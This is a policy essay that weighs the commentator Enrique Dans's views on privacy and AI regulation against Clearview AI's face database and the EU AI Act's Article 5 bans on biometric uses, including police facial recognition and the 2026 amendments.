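Clearview defends itself by saying that it uses only what anyone can see. Ducklin's *Clearview AI face-matching service set to be fined over $20m* quotes the company's description of its material as coming from "public-only sources". An ordinary search engine also copies public pages without asking, and few people think a detective should need permission to look at a photograph on the open internet.

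The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The European Data Protection Board does not think it covers face templates, because posting a photograph does not publish the template that software can extract from it. Often a friend or an employer posted the photograph, rather than the person in it. In practice, face search also links profiles that a person could otherwise keep separate, such as an anonymous dating profile and a work page.

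The second argument in Clearview's defence is that the tool works. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in January 2020 that the Indiana State Police solved a shooting within 20 minutes of trying it. A bystander had filmed the gunman, and Clearview found him in a social media video with his name in the caption. He had no driving licence and no adult arrest record, so police would not have found him in government files. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* reports that Clearview ranked among the most accurate systems in the world in tests by NIST, the American standards agency. It also describes how police in New Orleans relied on a faulty match to arrest an innocent Black man.

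Cases like the one in Indiana count against Dans's 2014 claim that storing everybody's data "never" helped to solve a crime. They don't affect his objection of principle, because although the gunman was a suspect, the billions of other pictures in the database were mostly of people nobody suspected of anything.

### A private database with public customers

In 2014, Dans excused companies because their users had agreed to something, however carelessly, and could leave. Clearview fails even this lenient test, because the people in its database have no contract with it and no account to close. Market pressure may not protect them either, since Clearview's customers are mostly police forces, who would be pleased if it held more faces. Clearview could satisfy them completely without protecting the people in the photographs.

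Dans also distinguished corporate from state abuse in the 2014 column, insisting that the data retention directive "was not a corporate abuse" because the state had forced companies to store the records. Clearview built its database on its own initiative, and the state pays for access. The effect on an innocent person is much the same, but the government does not need to pass a law that a court could annul. The old contrast between American distrust of the state and European distrust of companies does not help much here either. An American who shares photographs freely with companies but wants to keep them from the government may find that the government can search them anyway.

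His December 2025 argument fits Clearview less closely. The company is an example of data turning into concentrated power, but it sells identification, and nobody accuses it of steering what people buy or how they vote. A warning Dans gave in February 2026, in writing about compulsory identity checks on social networks, fits better. He argued that tools governments introduce for noble purposes end up being used to watch, discriminate or repress, and that "you never know who may come to govern".

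By 2026, Clearview's customers were using it for a wide range of purposes. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a US federal agency, wants six accounts to look for missing people. The bureau's records show that it had been using the system for months before it published the procurement notice. Pipitone found in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that airport police in Nashville have used it since May 2020. Cushing and Masnick note on the technology blog Techdirt that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations, also pays for it. All three search a database built from pictures, such as holiday photos, that people posted without knowing they would be used this way.

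Dans proposed his February 2026 remedies with Meta and TikTok in mind, and they work best on companies with something to lose in Europe. He complained that such firms treat fines as a cost of doing business, but Clearview does not pay its fines. He also said that Spain could not prosecute the heads of the big platforms outside the common European framework. He may be right about the government's plan, but Article 84 is part of that framework, and the Austrian complaint will test how far it allows national prosecutions.

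Data protection authorities can act against Clearview's customers more easily than against Clearview itself. Sweden's authority fined the national police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risk heavy fines if they use it.

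## AI regulation and Europe's bans on biometric uses

Dans has a reputation for opposing heavy AI regulation, which seems inconsistent with his wish to ban social networks. His columns since 2023 explain his objections more precisely. Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans several uses of biometric data, is a good test of how far those objections go.

### What Dans objects to

The earliest of these columns, *La IA y el cortoplacismo* (2023), argues against limiting AI to protect jobs. Dans was responding to a survey by a research centre at his own university, which had found that 68% of Europeans wanted governments to do so. He wrote that companies forbidden to replace workers with algorithms would lose to American and Chinese competitors and eventually close. He called regulation "a very powerful weapon" that politicians will use whenever voters are alarmed.

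In 2024 Dans turned to European regulation in general. In *Regula, que algo queda…* (2024), he did not reproach the EU for regulating, because it was trying to protect people's rights. He thought that a Facebook founded in Europe might never have become a tool for manipulating elections, though it would also have grown less. But he denied that Europe could lead the world by writing rules. In June, in *Estados Unidos inventa, China copia… y Europa regula* (2024), he complained that companies were leaving their newest functions, such as Tesla's self-driving and Apple's AI features, out of their European products. By Christmas he had lost patience, and in *Querida UE, no me protejas tanto* (2024) he described a "suffocating" climate and asked the EU to protect him "a little less". He still accepted that progress needs suitable regulation, and said the danger is greatest while a technology is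 young.

Dans gives little evidence that regulation has damaged European innovation. He says this is easy to prove by comparing how much Europe has invented in recent decades with how much the United States and China have. But that comparison cannot separate regulation from other causes, and he named several himself in March, including a fragmented market and many languages. His Apple example is also out of date. Apple blamed the delay of its features on a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, but brought them to European iPhones in spring 2025.

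*Multas millonarias por deepfakes* (September 2025) is the first of the columns located to mention the AI Act by name. It concerns a Spanish bill on labelling AI-generated content, with fines that Dans puts at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. He expected large platforms to cope, but thought small firms would have to buy labelling tools without knowing exactly what counted as AI-generated. He also expected that someone spreading a fake election video from a foreign server would escape punishment.

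A month later he welcomed Apply AI, a €1 billion EU programme to spread the technology through industries such as health and energy. In *Europa quiere aplicar la inteligencia artificial, no solo regularla* (2025), he wrote that Europe had become "in the eyes of many" keener to control than to create, a criticism he was reporting but clearly had some sympathy with. He argues that regulation should be "a platform, not a wall", creating trust and guaranteeing quality without slowing adoption, and adds that this does not mean giving up the protection of fundamental rights. He does not apply this distinction to individual articles of the AI Act, so it gives little guidance on any particular rule.

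Two columns from April 2026 take the same position. In *Europa quiere soberanía tecnológica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro* (2026), Dans credits Europe with setting standards in privacy and says it will probably do the same in AI, but warns that "regulating is not the same as competing". *¿Cae mal la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) comes closest to the question of pausing AI. In it, he criticises the industry for treating anyone who wants to slow AI down or regulate it more strictly as an obstacle, but he also thinks head-on opposition is short-sighted. He would regulate AI, audit it and subject it to explicit social goals, but not "stop the future".

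Dans thinks that there is too much regulation, that it comes too early and that small firms bear too much of the cost, but he does not oppose regulation itself. He also dislikes rules that ban the use of a technology rather than its abuse. He has a personal interest in the matter. He told Business Insider España in February 2026 that he was involved in TuringDream, a start-up that applies AI agents to education, and the AI Act classes some educational uses, such as grading students, as high-risk.

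### What Article 5 forbids

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to each level. Article 5 lists the banned uses. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines since that August. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, it is whichever is lower. Each country decides whether regulators may fine its public authorities, so a police force that broke the rules might not be fined.

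Four of the original eight bans concern faces and other biometric data.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scraping | AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases with images taken in bulk from the internet or camera footage | Collecting pictures of particular people |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and all other places |
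| Biometric categorisation | Sorting individuals to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Other traits, such as age, and the labelling of lawfully acquired data sets |
| Real-time remote biometric identification | Police use in publicly accessible places | Three exceptions, and use by private companies |

Police may use live identification under three exceptions, and only when strictly necessary. They may use it to search for missing persons and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify someone suspected of a crime on a fixed list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if that crime carries a maximum sentence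 of at least four years.

Even then, such use stays completely banned unless the country has passed a law allowing it. The police have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and ask a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, with limits on time, place and people. They may use the software only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. In an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop at once and delete everything. They may not base a decision that harms someone on a match alone.

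The EU's AI Act allows biometric searches after the event but classes them as high-risk. Police need approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time if they rely on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Police may not run indiscriminate searches that have no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. The makers of these systems must document them, test their accuracy and build in human oversight.

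A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the four biometric bans. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the start of the duties for face searches after the event from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendment also added two bans to Article 5, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator, these two bans apply from 2 December 2026.

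### The bans beside his arguments

Dans does not discuss any of the four biometric bans in the columns located, so what he would think of them is an inference.

The ban on scraping fits Dans's later views best. In February 2026 he wrote that prohibiting a business model is "very different" from prohibiting a group of people, and that commercial mass surveillance exists because politicians allowed it. Article 5 prohibits one such business model. It also means that victims don't have to discover that they are in a database and complain, a requirement that was the weak point of the Austrian decision on Clearview AI.

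The ban's reach is less certain. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results used there, so it may not cover a company that copies images of European faces in New York and sells searches only to American police. The ban would apply more easily to a European police force that searched such a database, although the force's lawyers could argue that it was using the database and not the system that built it. The ban also does not require the deletion of existing databases.

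The AI Act's bans on emotion recognition and categorisation address only part of Dans's objection. He objects to companies inferring things that people have not told them, and the method hardly matters to him. The bans cover inferences from a person's body or way of moving, so the ban on categorisation does not apply when Meta judges his income from his furniture. His other example is an advertisement based on a guess that he has cancer. Health is not among the characteristics listed in the categorisation ban, so the ban would not cover that guess even if it were made from his face, though the GDPR protects health data separately.

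The same gap exists in workplaces. An employer may not use software to read boredom or anger in its staff's faces. Recording their clicks to train a replacement, the subject of one of Dans's columns on Meta, infers no emotion and is not a banned practice. The ban on emotion recognition also does not cover a billboard that picks an advertisement to suit a passer-by's mood, although the operator will have to meet the high-risk duties and tell people about it. Dans worries about the manipulation of shoppers and voters, which mostly happens outside the offices and schools where the ban applies.

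Applied to police cameras, the rule in Dans's 2014 column on phone records would require a suspicion and a judge's approval. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes close to meeting the second requirement, which is more than Britain does. A network like Croydon's, where fixed cameras check faces against a general list, would be hard to fit into the article's exceptions. Article 5 does not meet the first requirement, because even a lawful search scans every passer-by, and the exception for missing persons needs no suspect. Someone who holds to the 2014 column would have to refuse a scan of a railway station for a kidnapped child or admit that the rule has exceptions, a choice Dans did not have to face when writing about phone records.

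The EU's AI Act has rules for facial recognition searches after the event that seem closer to the procedure Dans described. But they waive approval for the first identification of a possible suspect, which is what an investigator wants when the person in the picture is unidentified.

### Restricting uses and freeing development

Dans's views can be reconciled if he would restrict uses that harm people's rights but leave development free. His April 2026 column supports this reading, since he complains that people have often confused the misuse of a tool with the tool itself. Article 5 follows a similar logic. Anyone may still study how to recognise faces, because the Act exempts scientific research and most pre-market testing.

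An objection to Dans's position is that regulators need the documentation, logs and register of systems that he wants to spare small firms, because they cannot tell by looking at a camera whether it is counting people or measuring faces. The 2026 amendment shows how hard it is to separate relief for small firms from protection against surveillance. It gave smaller companies the simpler paperwork he had been asking for, but it also delayed the safeguards for police face searches by 16 months. Dans's position requires him to say whether that was a good exchange, and he has not done so in the texts located.

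This objection is strong against his general complaints about regulation but weaker against the bans. A start-up that makes software for farmers doesn't need a lawyer to avoid scraping faces. Its costs rise when the boundaries are unclear, and Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls the set of forbidden practices "ill-defined". But legislators can clarify a definition while keeping the ban. They can also require a lot of paperwork for a few dangerous uses and very little for the rest, which is roughly what the Act's risk levels are meant to do. If Dans accepts that, he disagrees with Brussels only about how much to regulate.

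Dans's views on fines are harder to reconcile. In September 2025 he called penalties of €35 million or 7% of turnover "disproportionate" for firms that fail to label AI content, though the same maximums apply to untargeted scraping. Five months later he complained that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. He could hold both views if he wants small fines for bad labelling and enormous ones for spying, but then his objection is not to the size of the penalty itself.

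Dans also changes his mind about paternalism. In December 2024 he was furious that his Tesla kept checking whether he was awake and had his hands on the wheel, and he told the EU to stop treating him like an imbecile. In a February 2026 interview he denied that banning social networks for everyone would be paternalistic, because the ban would simply enforce the law. He also predicted that it would clear the way for new, more European networks, so in this case he expected a strict rule to encourage innovation. A sleeping driver endangers other people on the road, so the difference can't quite be explained by saying that a driver accepts a risk for himself whereas surveillance harms society. Dans seems to judge such rules case by case, and he is noticeably gentler on a product he enjoys than on one he despises.

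### Hungary, Brussels and the word "marginal"

In December 2025 Dans wrote that only "marginal voices" and isolated proposals in Europe sought to weaken privacy in the name of security, competitiveness or the fight against crime. He called them exceptions that meet with controversy and resistance.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, and the government banned the Budapest Pride march, citing the protection of children. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán planned to identify and prosecute participants, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse*. The organisation credits protests from across Europe with preventing this. If that is right, public pressure did more to stop the plan than the AI Act, even though Article 5 of the Act had applied for months.

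Walking in a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so police could not lawfully have used live facial recognition to identify the marchers. They might instead have photographed the marchers and searched for their faces later. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not cover a search the next week. The Act's limits on such later searches were not yet in force, and the amendment has delayed them until December 2027. Police would still have had to show strict necessity under the 2016 directive on police data.

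Dans does not mention Hungary in the columns located, but the Hungarian case fits what he wrote about compulsory identity checks in February 2026. He imagined a system introduced "to protect the children", extended the next day to disinformation and the day after to good behaviour or national security. In Hungary, protecting children was itself the reason for identifying adults at a march.

The second counterexample came from the European Commission, which is hardly a marginal voice. On 19 November 2025, five weeks before his column, it proposed loosening several data rules in the Digital Omnibus package. A study for the European Parliament covers the disputes over two of the changes. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the individual. A firm holding face templates without names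 could try to use that argument. The other would restrict people's right to see the data a company has on them. Requesting that data is one of the few ways to find out whether a company has one's face in its database. A less worrying change would make it easier to use biometric checks that stay under the person's own control, as on a phone.

The AI amendments passed quickly, but the part of the package that would change the GDPR met more resistance. According to the law firm Garrigues, in July 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, had no common position on it and Parliament was still deliberating. But controversy does not always stop a proposal. Hermann (2026), in *EU Chat Control Could Spell an End to Private Messaging*, describes how Parliament rejected a renewal of temporary rules on scanning private messages in March and then passed it on 9 July. Dans was right that such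 plans provoke a fight, but wrong to call the people behind them marginal, since they include a national government and the institution that drafts EU law.

### A complete ban or better rules

Hartzog, the American law professor who wants to ban facial recognition altogether, would not be satisfied with Article 5. He and Selinger wrote that "the future of human flourishing depends upon facial recognition technology being banned", in a passage quoted by Stanford CIS. Part of his reasoning is that governments already hold the names and faces of law-abiding people in their driving-licence records, so once the cameras are in place, a state needs only permission to identify almost everybody. An exception for terrorism would then be easy to widen. A complete ban would also prevent police from using the technology to find missing children and solve shootings, and might stop people from unlocking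 their phones with their faces.

Lorenzo Cotino, now president of the AEPD, takes the other side, arguing in the subtitle of his article on facial recognition that it is better to regulate well than to prohibit badly. Two of his examples are countries that deployed the technology without clear rules, before its legality was settled. He notes that the Netherlands has used such systems since 2016 despite its data protection authority's strong reservations, and that the system Italy's data protection authority rejected in 2021 had been in use since 2019. Article 5 is fairly close to what he recommends, because it requires police to have a law, a stated purpose and approval before they use facial recognition.

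Hungary is a problem for Cotino, since good rules depend on the government that applies them, and for Hartzog, since a parliament that can authorise face searches can also repeal a ban. But outsiders can catch a breach more easily under a complete ban, because a journalist only has to find the software on a police computer. Cotino's approach requires somebody to check every approval and watchlist, and whether each claimed emergency was real.

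Dans's call to regulate and audit AI is close to Cotino's position. But when he considered age checks for social networks, he acknowledged that cryptography could in principle prove someone's age without revealing who they are, and still thought it naive to expect Spain to introduce it safely. If he trusts the state as little with face templates, he is closer to Hartzog.
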